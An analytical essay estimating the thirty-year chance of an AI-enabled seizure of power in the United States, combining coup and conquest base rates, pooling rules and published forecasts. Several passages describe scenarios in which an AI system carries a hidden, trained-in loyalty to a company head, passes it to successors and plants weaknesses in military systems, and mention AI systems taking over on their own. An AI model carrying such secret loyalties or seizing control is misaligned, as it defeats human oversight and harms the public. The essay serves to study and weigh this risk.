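The three recent attempts in South Korea, the United States and Brazil imply about a 6% chance of an attempt in one rich democracy over thirty years, and V-Dem's Western episodes imply 19%. The 10% estimate lies between these figures. Doubling it for the second future is a guess, meant to account for company heads and for Forethought's suggestion that leaders might consider a seizure only when they see a clear opportunity.

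The past cases don't separate loyal force from failed resistance, so only their combined probability can be checked against those cases. In the first future, that probability is 25%, which falls between the one in five estimated from the three failed attempts and the one third estimated for declines in Western democracies. Resistance by ordinary citizens is particularly hard to estimate. ICNC's *Civil Resistance Against Coups* (2017) criticizes most research on coups for ignoring it and focusing on palace intrigue and leaders' personalities.

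Svolik's data help estimate the last link, whether a seizure of power lasts. About half of past breakdowns and coups lasted. If AI removed the threat from insiders, who account for 68% of forced exits, and left the other threats unchanged, the hazard of losing power would fall to 32% of its former level. A 50% chance of surviving a given period would then rise to 0.5^0.32, or about 80%. This may overstate the plotter's chances, because many democracies recover through elections rather than palace coups.

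We can now put the two futures into the transport formula, with *z* as the extent to which AI has replaced helpers. If there is a 25% chance that AI replaces most of them in time, the thirty-year probability is 0.25 × 10.2% + 0.75 × 1.25%, or 3.5%. A 10% chance of replacement gives 2.1%, and a 60% chance gives 6.6%. But the 10.2%, from the table's second column, isn't a rate observed in any past population. Most of its inputs are judgements, and the formula organises the estimate but doesn't supply the missing evidence.

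Steckler argues that takeover is improbable because so many unlikely events would all have to happen. Long chains of events are improbable, but multiplying the probabilities of the links can give too low an estimate when the links share a cause. Suppose a forecaster with the same 25% chance of replacement averages each link's probability across the two futures and then multiplies the averages. The result is 2.4%, about a third too low, because the links tend to become easier together. In the future where AI replaces soldiers, it is also likely to weaken resistance and help the plotter stay in power.

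### The older quarrel over the outside view

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued over whether to reason first from causes or from past cases. In their 2005 exchange, Yudkowsky objected that if a reference class isn't immediately obvious, nobody can make one up and call it an outside view. They resumed the argument in a long debate on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person in June 2011, as LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records.

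Yudkowsky's *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008) distinguishes classes based on similarity from classes based on causes. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it killed other people who drank it, or because one knows how it acts on nerves and muscles, even without having seen anyone drink it. Yudkowsky argued that Hanson's grouping of farming, industry and self-improving AI already relied on a causal judgement about what they had in common, and that Hanson ought to state and defend that judgement.

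In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson answered that he had never claimed there was one true analogy. Past jumps in growth gave him a useful but weak starting estimate. He preferred to reason with concepts that a research community had already tested on related problems, here the economics of growth, and distrusted categories invented for the new case.

Some of the five mechanisms are more reliable than others by Hanson's standard. Singh and Svolik each tested their ideas on hundreds of cases. Nobody has tested how a secretly loyal AI system would affect a coup, and "capability gap" covers advantages as different as steel swords and a better language model. A forecaster who follows Hanson would move away from the coup and backsliding rates only where a tested mechanism justifies doing so.

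Kokotajlo thinks much of the quarrel comes from loose language. His *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) lists many things people call the outside view, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts and dismissing an idea because it sounds weird. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, and complained that the other uses benefited from the good reputation of reference classes. He wanted people to name the method they were using, and to say "analogy" when the sample is small or the similarity weak. One reviewer thought the distinction between inside and outside views was too useful to give up, and that asking people to be more specific would be enough.

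By Kokotajlo's definition, coups are a reference class, and his comparison to three conquistadors is an analogy. The chain is a causal model rather than either of these, though it takes some of its numbers from reference classes. Calling it an outside view would make it sound better supported than it is.

Mechanism matching narrows the range, mainly by removing the highest figures. Someone who accepts Singh's account has little reason to apply the rate for all states to the American army. Among the remaining figures, much of the disagreement is about which mechanisms to choose and what values to give the links. Raising each of four links by half multiplies the result by about five, so a determined forecaster can still reach almost any answer. Yudkowsky suggested listing the underlying events without their labels and seeing how much they imply. Doing that for the second column leaves very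 little evidence, since no government has ever replaced most of its helpers.

Matching by mechanism does make the disagreement easier to investigate. No observation would settle whether a seizure is more like a coup or a conquest, but people who disagree about whether AI will replace human helpers can watch whether armed forces buy systems that act without human operators, whether those systems refuse illegal orders, and how many people would have to agree before anyone could change their instructions.

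## Weighting and combining the estimates

Mechanism matching gives reasons to trust some reference classes more than others, but a forecaster who wants a single number still has to combine their estimates. Most of these estimates describe different events, so they have to be made comparable first.

| Class | Range | What the range measures | Same event as the question? | Figure to combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
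| Coups in all states | 20–68% | A successful coup in an average state, lasting or not | No | 27% |
| Coups in rich democracies | 0.5–6% | A coup or breakdown of democracy, lasting or not | No | 1.5% |
| Elected leaders who dismantle checks | 2–15% | A lasting breakdown of American democracy, with or without unchecked control | No | 4% |
| Hegemonic bids | 0.3–6% | Lasting control by a foreign conqueror, or by leaders whose country dominated its rivals | Yes | 1% |
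| Small conquering forces | 23–71% | Success per attempt | No | 1% |
| Technological monopolies | 0.4–6% | A lasting seizure by whoever leads in AI | Yes | 1.5% |

The last column converts each range into one rough figure for the thirty-year question. The figures for the two coup classes assume that half of all seizures last. The 4% figure is near the middle of the 1% to 8% estimated for a leader with unchecked control. The 1% for small conquering forces is mostly a guess about how often anyone will try. Even after conversion, the first three figures describe seizures by any means in a world without advanced AI.

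Skipping the conversion would raise the average from 6% (the figures in the last column) to 18% (the midpoints of the unconverted ranges), mostly because it would treat a success rate per attempt as a thirty-year probability.

### Averaging probabilities or odds

The simplest way to combine estimates is to average the probabilities, which statisticians call linear pooling. With weights *w* that add up to one, the pooled probability is

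w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

Logarithmic pooling works with odds instead. It converts each probability *p* into odds, o = p / (1 − p), and takes their weighted geometric mean:

pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ.

Dividing the pooled odds by one plus the pooled odds turns them back into a probability.

The two rules give similar results when the estimates are close together, but not when they differ by orders of magnitude. Estimates of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 46% average 14%, but logarithmic pooling gives about 4%. The three lowest estimates hardly affect the average, which would still be 13% if all three were zero. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives this as a reason to prefer logarithmic pooling, in which very low estimates have more influence.

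The next table applies both rules to the six converted figures, using three sets of weights. One weights the classes equally, one favours classes more similar to the AI case, and one favours classes with more data. The last two sets are rough judgements.

| Weights | All states | Rich democracies | Elected leaders | Hegemonic bids | Small forces | Monopolies | Average of probabilities | Pooled odds |
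|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 6.0% | 2.6% |
| Similarity | 5% | 25% | 40% | 5% | 5% | 20% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Amount of data | 50% | 20% | 20% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 14.7% | 8.2% |

With equal weights, changing the rule for combining the estimates lowers the result from 6.0% to 2.6%, a bigger change than keeping the average and switching to similarity weights.

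The equal-weight average is more sensitive to very high estimates, and the pooled-odds estimate is more sensitive to very low ones. Removing the all-states class cuts the average from 6.0% to 1.8%, but lowers the pooled-odds estimate only from 2.6% to 1.6%. Treisman's model with the Lexical Index implies a thirty-year risk of about 0.0006% for the United States. Adding it as a seventh class would lower the average only from 6.0% to 5.1%, but would cut the pooled-odds estimate from 2.6% to 0.8%.

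The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects to logarithmic pooling partly for this reason. It also shows that the pooled probabilities may not add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. Pooling the odds gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Averaging the probabilities gives every event one third. The post argues that averaging is right when one source is roughly correct and nobody knows which.

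One reader replied with the example of a lottery. If nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten, the average is about one in 100, and buying a ticket looks like a bargain. Another reader pointed out that the tenth person is sometimes the only one who has looked up the answer. We can't tell from the numbers alone which situation we are in.

Neither rule is right when the sources have independent evidence. In an example from the same post, two experts start at 50% and each finds separate evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%, so the combined estimate should be 10%. If both had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined estimate should be 50%. Thorn's formula for Robert's car does this kind of calculation with a fixed starting point of 50%.

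Pooling odds has usually done better in practice. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* cites Satopää and colleagues (2014), who compared methods on the forecasts of about 1,300 people answering 69 geopolitical questions. On roughly 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, pooled odds had a Brier score (mean squared error, so lower is better) of 0.116, and averaged probabilities had a score of 0.122. Giving recent forecasts more weight made a larger difference than the choice between these two methods, because pooled odds scored 0.130 without that weighting.

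But those tests pooled the judgements of people who had each considered the whole question, while an estimate from a reference class draws only on that class's cases. The similarity row shows that the choice of rule also matters much less if the all-states class gets a small weight, as mechanism matching suggests it should.

### Choosing the weights

*Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022), a review of pooling methods, calls equal weights the simplest choice. The alternatives usually optimise some quantity, which depends on what the weights are meant to represent. *Model Combination and Adjustment* proposes weighting outside views by how reliably each one predicts, then adjusting the result for what is known about the case. The post *combining forecasts* scores each class out of ten for its number of cases and its similarity to the new one. In its example, which estimates whether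 a book would stay near the top of a ranking, the class with the most data was also the least similar. Coups in all states are likewise the class with the most data and the least similarity to an AI-enabled power seizure.

Steinhardt and Jagadeesan show in *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)* that if the estimates are unbiased and their errors independent, the best weight for each is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of its error. They think this is too aggressive in practice, because errors are seldom independent, and tend to use something closer to 1/σ.

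Bias is the bigger difficulty. The all-states figure of 46% is based on 245 successful coups, so its range from sampling error is only about 42% to 50%. It is the most precise estimate in relative terms, and weighting by sampling error alone would give it most of the weight. But a precise rate for all states can still be a very poor estimate for the United States. A forecaster can increase σ to allow for differences between the reference class and the United States, but has to judge how large the increase should be.

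Steinhardt and Jagadeesan also give a formula for correlated errors. The best weights are proportional to S⁻¹**1**, where *S* is the covariance matrix of the errors and **1** is a column of ones. Suppose three classes have errors with equal variance, two of the errors have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is independent. The two correlated classes get 26% of the weight each, and the independent one gets 47%. With very strong correlations, the formula can produce negative weights, which are hard to defend to anyone who disagrees with the result.

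A hierarchical model lets a class with few events borrow from the others. It assumes that each class has its own hazard and that these hazards come from a common distribution. The estimate for one class is then

(events + a) / (exposure + b),

where a/b is the average hazard across the classes. The number *b* expresses how many country-years of evidence the common distribution is worth, and it is small when the classes differ greatly.

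Przeworski and Limongi's six income bands suit this method because the event counted in each is the same, a breakdown of democracy. Their annual hazards range from zero to 12.5% and average 4%. Matching the average and the spread gives a rough *a* of 0.74 and *b* of 18. The richest band, with no breakdowns in 619 country-years, then gets a hazard of 0.12% a year, or 3.4% over thirty years, compared with 5% from Laplace's rule. In the poorest band, which has only 72 country-years, the annual hazard falls from 12.5% to about 11%.

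It's much harder to justify a common distribution for income bands, conquistadors and oil monopolies. A hierarchical model can improve the estimates within the coup data, but it can't measure how relevant those data are to AI.

### Rival estimates and separate routes

Averaging is reasonable when the classes estimate the same probability. The two coup classes do, since both are used to estimate the chance that officers or officials overthrow the American government. But a coup, a president's gradual takeover and a seizure by the head of an AI company are different ways that power could be seized, so the chance of at least one is higher than the chance of any one alone.

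If the figures for coups in rich democracies, elected leaders and monopolies represent those three routes, and the routes are independent, the total is

1 − 0.985 × 0.96 × 0.985 = 6.9%.

Their average is only 2.3%. Including hegemonic bids raises the total to 7.8%. This total is somewhat too high, because the monopoly figure covers whoever leads in AI, and that could be a president already counted among the elected leaders. If the categories overlapped completely, the total would be 4%, the largest of the separate figures.

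It seems better to average the estimates for each route and then add the averages, which gives 4% to 8%. Averaging all six classes with the similarity weights gives 2.5% or 3.7%, depending on the rule. A range of about 2% to 8% covers both results and includes the chain estimate of 3.5%, though most of the inputs don't account for AI making a seizure easier.

### An earlier exercise with six classes

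The nearest precedent, *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023), is about a different danger. It uses reference classes to estimate the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes human extinction by 2070 and the share of humanity's resources that AGI would control. The table gives the paper's weighted averages for the first fifty years.

| Class | Extinction, arithmetic | Extinction, geometric | Resources, arithmetic | Resources, geometric |
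|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more intelligent species | 6.7% | 0.5% | 6.0% | 0.01% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0.0004% | – | – |
| Governments and corporations | – | – | 20% | 29% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% | 14% | 9% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0.14% | 31% | 56% |
| Defective products | 2.3% | 0.06% | – | – |

Some of these entries measure something else. The "resources" columns for inventions give the chance that a major invention transforms society, and the product figures count serious defects, such as those that lead to car recalls.

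Even within one class, Freitas-Groff's estimate depends heavily on which species he averages over. About half of all large animal species died out soon after humans arrived. He knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven species of great ape, so the eight species caused the extinction of 6% of large animal species on average. Averaging over about 450 primate species gives 0.1%.

Freitas-Groff starts with equal weights, reduces them for classes that largely repeat each other, and makes exceptions where intuition strongly favours a class. He gives the most weight to the arrival of intelligent species, followed by the known extinction threats. Across all the classes, the arithmetic mean for extinction is about 4%, more than a hundred times the geometric mean of about 0.03%. He summarises the extinction range as one in 10,000 to one in six. For control of resources, the range is 5% to 60%,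 with means of 16% and 26%.

The summary also seems to contain a calculation error. The estimates of AI's future share of the economy run from 34% to 69%, but the summary gives their arithmetic mean as 31%. Weights that add up to one can't produce a mean below the lowest estimate. Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough and invites readers to change the weights in his spreadsheet.

One reader suggested that the other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared were a closer comparison than mammoths or lions. Freitas-Groff had looked into this and thought that *Homo sapiens* might have driven one of about eighteen species extinct, but that the evidence was too unclear to use. The comparison did lead him to give more weight to the class of intelligent species. Another reader found the listed reasons to distrust each class overwhelming and feared that the exercise would create a false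 sense of security. That is a fair objection to treating the range as a forecast. Freitas-Groff's own final estimates were higher than his reference classes suggested.

A third reader asked what AI control of resources would mean for human autonomy. Freitas-Groff answered that people would keep their autonomy if they decided what the AI systems did with those resources. The answer to the thirty-year question also depends on which people decide. AI could control 60% of the economy under an elected government or under a dictator, so the table of seizure estimates can't include his resource figures.

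### How accurate is reference class forecasting?

The best evidence comes from construction. Bent Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes the method's first practical use, in British transport planning in 2004. For roads, the reference class was 172 completed projects. Cost overruns were at most 10% in 40% of the projects and at most 32% in 80% of them. A planner willing to accept a one-in-five risk of going over budget would therefore add 32% to the estimate.

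*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) found that the average overrun on large British projects fell from 38% to 5% after the government made reference class forecasting compulsory. British planners aimed to keep half of their transport projects within budget, and 62% stayed within it. American planners, who used other methods, aimed for 70% and achieved 53%.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The earlier British figure comes from a separate review of 50 public projects of many kinds, while Park's sample was 39 transport projects. Park also left out cancelled projects and cost increases during planning. Even with reference classes, the British results ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. The method seems to have corrected a general tendency to underestimate costs, but it was far less successful at predicting individual projects' costs.

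Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 61 articles on the method and found generally positive results, with exceptions. In one study, the method beat other techniques only when the past projects were very similar to the new one. In another, of 57 World Bank-financed hydropower projects, it would have stopped some bad dams but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* describes one project, the Signalling Programme, for which the method was inaccurate. Few studies of any kind have tested similarity weights.

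The evidence from geopolitics is less direct. Freitas-Groff cites Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* for the finding that the best forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it. That habit may explain part of their success, but they also update often and work hard. Most of the questions in Tetlock's tournaments resolved within about a year, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes.

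Nobody can learn that way from a thirty-year forecast of a rare event. If someone correctly gave each of a hundred independent events a 3% chance, there would still be a one-in-five chance that at most one of them happened. A forecaster whose estimates were three times too high could easily have the same record.

Flyvbjerg argues that the outside view helps most with "nonroutine projects", by which he means projects that are new to a particular place or organisation. A city building its first metro, for example, can consult the records of many other cities. AI-enabled power seizures have no such records. The construction evidence therefore supports looking at past cases, but it doesn't show that these six classes will predict well.

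### Rules against choosing classes to suit a conclusion

taw's proposal was that the parties agree on their classes in advance. This would stop someone from adding a new class after seeing an unwelcome result. It works less well when people already know roughly what each class will show, because they can then choose a conclusion by choosing the list. Agreeing on the data set, the years and the definition of success is more useful, because few people can predict how those details will affect the figure.

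Penalising overlap stops a forecaster from shifting the average by counting the same class more than once. For example, there are several lists of coups, and entering the all-states class three times, once for each list, would raise the equal-weight average from 6% to 11%. Dividing the class's weight among the three entries brings the average back to 6%. Less obvious overlaps are harder to correct. A plotter's dependence on helpers affects four of the six classes, but nobody has measured how strongly the errors in those four estimates are correlated.

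Opponents could also choose the weights together. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan describe the Delphi method, in which people forecast separately, share their reasoning, revise their forecasts and average them. They can share anonymously or exchange reasons without numbers, which should make it harder to bargain towards a preferred total. Each side could write down its weights for the reference classes before seeing the pooled result. The procedure won't help if both sides have overlooked the same class.

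Another test is how well each class would have predicted past surprises. Hungary's democratic breakdown in 2018 surprised people who expected the country's income to protect its democracy. Suppose one class implies a 4% chance of breakdown over thirty years for every rich democracy, and another implies 47% for every democracy. A common score is the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, where scores closer to zero are better. On Hungary, the 47% class scores −0.8 and the 4% class scores −3.2.

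But each rich democracy that survives gives the 47% class a score of −0.6 and the 4% class a score of −0.04, so five survivals are enough to put the 4% class ahead overall. Scoring classes only on surprises would favor whichever class always predicts disaster, so the test should include every country that was at risk. Even then, it can't be applied to classes such as the conquistadors, which yield no predictions about modern democracies.

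### Do the weights only restate opinions?

A sceptic can object that a weighted average of the six converted figures can be anything from 1% to 27%, depending on the weights. Someone who already believes the risk is 10% can get that answer by giving the all-states class a weight of about a third and dividing the rest equally among the other five classes, and someone who believes it is 2% can do the same with a weight of less than 1%. The calculation then makes both opinions look like results, so the sceptic would say it is more honest to state the opinion and leave out the table.

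Freitas-Groff responds to the charge of reference class tennis by arguing that some classes are more plausible than others, and that we can at least see which ones a high or low estimate relies on. In his exercise, people should worry more about AI the more they rely on what humans did to other animals. *Multitudinous outside views* similarly recommends combining several classes instead of defending a single one. Stating the weights also lets us test them on other forecasts, which we can't do with a bare opinion. Someone who gives the all-states class a weight of a third for AI should be willing to use the same weight when forecasting an ordinary coup in the United States, but few people would be.

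Weighting the reference classes can narrow the disagreement but can't settle it. The forecasters who estimate 2% and 10% may agree about monopolies, conquest and elected leaders, and disagree only about how much American officers resemble officers elsewhere. They can investigate that, starting with how South Korean troops behaved in December 2024.

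## Comparing the result with published forecasts

The reference classes and the causal chain give an answer of about 2% to 8% to the thirty-year question. People who study AI-enabled power seizures have published probabilities ranging from 2% to 23%. No two of these forecasts describe the same event under the same conditions, so they must be converted before being compared with the historical estimates or with one another.

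### What the forecasters estimated

On the AXRP podcast in August 2025, Tom Davidson estimated a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, but did not specify a time period. He called the number "very made up" and said he would give roughly the same figure for AI systems taking over on their own.

Davidson offered a calculation only when the host asked for his reasons. He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would develop superintelligent AI, that power over it would be concentrated in those companies or the government, and that company heads would want more influence. He was less sure that an executive would do something as extreme as training a secret loyalty into an AI system, or that the plan would work, and suggested 40% for each.

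Multiplying two 40% steps gives 16%, not 10%. The fairly likely conditions could account for the difference, since three conditions at 85% each would lower 16% to 9.8%. But Davidson then said that 10% might be too low, because either a company head or a president could seize power and perhaps the two risks should be added.

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, from October 2025, considers only company heads. The team's guesses at the probability that a chief executive will use AI to become a dictator range from 2% to 20%, assuming AI systems don't themselves take over. The team thinks the probability is higher if takeovers by a small group also count. In the accompanying scenario, a chief executive has an AI system hide a loyalty to him in its successors, and he ends up ruling from behind the president.

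That scenario assumes that developers can give AI the goals they intend, that nobody can reliably check what those goals are, that one company has a commanding lead, and that its head is power-hungry. The 2–20% estimate doesn't directly depend on any of these assumptions, only on there being no AI takeover.

The highest figure, which appeared in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, comes from *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026). nonplus puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The estimate combines gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates, and nonplus describes the ranges as wide.

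Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two routes nonplus considers most likely are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and an elected leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to just 8% or so, mainly because the company's own government could notice the company's growing power and step in.

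*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three Delphi rounds in late 2025. For each AI risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. On average, they gave "power centralization" an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%). The average fell to 11% when they assumed that governments and organisations would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

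The Delphi study covers a much broader event than a seizure of power. The experts rated any AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to an unfair distribution of benefits and greater inequality. Catastrophic harm could mean authoritarian lock-in, over a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A monopoly that overcharged its customers for years might qualify without threatening any government.

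### Putting the forecasts on one scale

nonplus's forecast is conditional on both superintelligence and successful alignment, so it has to be multiplied by the chance that both happen. An 80% chance that superintelligence arrives within thirty years, the value used for strong AI in the monopoly estimates, is a reasonable start but may be too low. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) describes an interview in which Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. His forecast is about what AI could do and doesn't include the chance that a person would try to use it that way.

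Estimates of the alignment condition differ more. Kokotajlo, who now works at the AI Futures Project, told Luisa Rodriguez that he puts the chance of a good future at 25–30% and expects AI takeover by default. His estimate of the chance of avoiding AI takeover should be somewhat higher, because some futures without it, such as a human dictatorship, would also be bad. By contrast, Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. That implies at least a 92% chance of avoiding extinction from AI, but AI could still take over without killing everyone.

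The conversions below use low, central and high probabilities of 25%, 60% and 95%, both for alignment succeeding and for avoiding AI takeover. They leave out seizures in futures where these conditions fail. Including a 20% chance that superintelligence never arrives would add only about 0.25 percentage points, because the chain gave a 1.25% risk of seizure if most helpers are still human.

nonplus's event also has to be narrowed to the American government. An autocracy that overtook the democracies might dominate the world without replacing the government in Washington. Suppose that all of the 8% for company leaders counts, along with half of the remaining 15 points. The relevant part of the 23% is then 15.5%, and the central conversion is

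15.5% × 80% × 60% = 7.4%.

Davidson's 10% estimate is already for the United States and has no stated conditions, so it only needs a time period. If four fifths of the risk he had in mind falls within thirty years, the estimate becomes 8%. Two independent routes with a 10% risk each, all within thirty years, would give 19%. For the AI Futures Project, the geometric mean of 2% and 20% is 6.3%, and multiplying by a 60% chance of avoiding AI takeover gives 3.8%.

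| Forecast | Published figure | Central thirty-year figure | Range | Routes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 10% | 8% | 8–19% | Company heads and presidents |
| AI Futures Project | 2–20% | 4% | 0.5–19% | Company heads |
| nonplus, all routes | 23% | 7% | 1.6–17% | All |
| nonplus, company leaders only | 8% | 4% | 1.6–6% | Company heads |
| Saeri and colleagues | 18% by 2030 | No reliable conversion | – | Any harmful concentration of power |

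The ranges reflect uncertainty about the conversion more than the forecasters' own uncertainty. The event that nonplus forecast also excludes cases where a person takes control of the American government but not of humanity's future, so the converted figures for that forecast could be too low.

The condition about AI takeover is hard to apply even in principle. Hadshar reports in *New 80k problem profile* that some people object to separating human from AI takeovers, because most takeovers would involve both kinds of power-seeking and be hard to classify at the time. Similarly, the AI Futures Project says of its own scenario that, from the outside, a chief executive seizing power with a loyal AI looks much the same as an AI using the chief executive and later turning on him. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same events and still report different probabilities, because one counts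 the mixed cases as human seizures and the other doesn't.

After conversion, the forecasts that cover more than one route come to 7% or 8%, near the top of the historical range. Before conversion, nonplus's forecast of 23% was more than six times the chain's 3.5%. After conversion, it is about twice the chain's, so most of the apparent disagreement comes from the two forecasts covering different events and assuming different conditions.

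The gap is similar for the company route. Both forecasts for company heads convert to about 4%, compared with 1.5% from technological monopolies. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both conversions use the same 60%.

### What explains the gap

The easiest explanation to check is that a forecast covers a broader event, because a reader can ask whether the forecaster would count particular borderline cases. The Delphi figure covers a much broader event than seizure. An 18% chance every five years would add up to 70% over thirty years, and few people would put the thirty-year risk of seizure that high. At a constant rate, the study would imply a 5% risk of seizure over thirty years if about one in twenty of the catastrophes the experts had in mind were seizures. The published results don't show whether the share was higher or lower.

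The survey's format may also have raised its figures. The experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with pragmatic mitigations. People who have to spread points over five levels may put a few on the worst level for almost any risk. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. They also found that the experts disagreed more about power centralization than about risks with observable precedents, such as cybercrime.

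A forecast can also be too high because its chain leaves out steps. Davidson's two steps are an executive's decision and the plan's technical success, but the technical step contains several obstacles that he described earlier in the interview. Someone could test a stored copy of the model years later and find the hidden loyalty. The armed forces will probably use hundreds of specialised AI systems rather than one general model, so the plotter's AI would have to build weaknesses into many of them without military reviewers noticing. If there are three such obstacles, a 40% chance of technical success requires about a 74% chance of overcoming each.

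His two steps also don't explicitly include resistance by courts and the public, or the chance that control lasts. If the plotter has an 80% chance of succeeding at each of those steps, as in the chain's future where AI has replaced most helpers, his 16% falls to 10%, which matches his headline figure, although he didn't derive it that way. But leaving out a route makes the estimate too low, as Davidson noticed when he wondered whether to add the risk from presidents. A reader should therefore list each route and its steps, and ask for the probability of every step given the ones before it.

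Some of the gap could be a real effect of AI. The historical classes mostly describe a world without it, while the forecasters assume it becomes extremely powerful. One way to test this is to ask the forecaster for the same probability assuming AI stops improving today. If the answer falls to 2% or 3%, AI accounts for most of the difference. If it stays near 8%, the forecaster is probably more pessimistic about American democracy than the historical record suggests, and evidence about courts and elections would be more relevant than evidence about AI.

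If AI has replaced most of the people a plotter needs, the chain gives a 10% risk, not far below the 15.5% derived from nonplus's forecast for a world with aligned superintelligence. The chain's overall figure is lower partly because it gives such replacement only a 25% chance, whereas the conversion of nonplus's forecast gives aligned superintelligence a 48% chance (80% × 60%). Using 48% in the chain would raise its result from 3.5% to 5.6%, closing about half of the gap with the converted forecast's 7.4%. The two conditions aren't identical, since an army could still have human soldiers years after superintelligence arrived. Even so, much of the disagreement is about how soon AI will be able to replace people and how quickly governments will let it.

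A forecast that depends on a causal mechanism should change when the mechanism does. Cotra argues that the danger from a company a few months ahead depends heavily on how fast AI progress accelerates, so someone who accepts her argument should give a much lower probability if progress stays gradual. nonplus's low figure for company leaders relies on governments noticing a company's growing power, so it should rise if a company could keep its best systems secret for longer. If a forecaster's number doesn't change with these assumptions, the stated mechanism probably didn't produce it.

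Shared assumptions are harder to detect because they make forecasts agree. The AI Futures Project says its scenario draws heavily on Forethought's report about AI-enabled coups, and it thanks Davidson and both his co-authors for feedback. nonplus's forecast appeared in Forethought's newsletter. If the errors in these three forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, averaging them reduces uncertainty only as much as averaging 1.15 independent forecasts would. The historical estimate isn't fully independent either, because Forethought's reasoning is part of why the chain doubles the chance of an attempt in its AI future.

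The Delphi panel drew on a much wider group, but its members saw one another's ratings and reasons between rounds, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to volunteer. Saeri and colleagues also cite research in which subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, did. The forecasting tournaments they mention were about the chance of AI killing huge numbers of people. The estimate in one was about a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. Estimates for a catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, and one tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths. A seizure of power needn't kill anyone, so these figures can't replace the missing comparison.

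To test how much shared assumptions matter, someone could put the thirty-year question, with its exact definition, to superforecasters and to scholars of coups and democratic decline, with each person giving a first answer before reading the others' arguments. If these outsiders start near 2% and move to 8% after reading Forethought's case, the gap comes from an argument that people can examine. If they understand the argument and still say 2%, the next step is to compare their probabilities for each link in the chain with those of the AI forecasters and find where they differ.

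## Deciding on safeguards when the estimate stays wide

The combined estimate is about 2% to 8%, but someone who distrusts both the weights and the published forecasts could defend any estimate from 0.1% to 20%. The width of that range matters only when different estimates within it would lead to different decisions, which is true for some safeguards but not all.

### The break-even rule

Let *p* be the chance of a seizure within thirty years, *L* the loss if it happens, and *C* the cost of a safeguard that removes a fraction *r* of the risk. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss is (1 − r)pL plus the cost C. The safeguard is worth having when rpL is greater than C, or

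p > C / (rL).

If a safeguard removes 10% of the risk and L is 1,000 times C, the safeguard is worth adopting when the risk is above 1%. The range of 0.1% to 20% extends both above and below that threshold, so it doesn't settle the decision, but anyone who accepts the narrower range of 2% to 8% should support the safeguard. If L is 100,000 times C, the threshold falls to 0.01%, a tenth of the lowest estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 20% should then both support the safeguard, even if they disagree about the reference class.

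Suppose the loss is worth $30 trillion, roughly what the American economy produces in a year. The safeguard in the first case then costs $30 billion over thirty years, and the one in the second costs $300 million. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public round of grants on AI-enabled power concentration, worth $4 million. Even at a 0.1% risk, a programme of that size would break even by removing one part in 7,500 of the risk. That is a small reduction, but the calculation doesn't show whether a particular programme would achieve it.

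### Choosing without a single probability

Some people won't name a single probability because they think the evidence doesn't support one. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, warn that stronger assumptions give stronger but less credible conclusions. Their warning is about missing data in surveys and medical trials, but it applies equally to anyone who picks weights for six reference classes to get a narrow answer.

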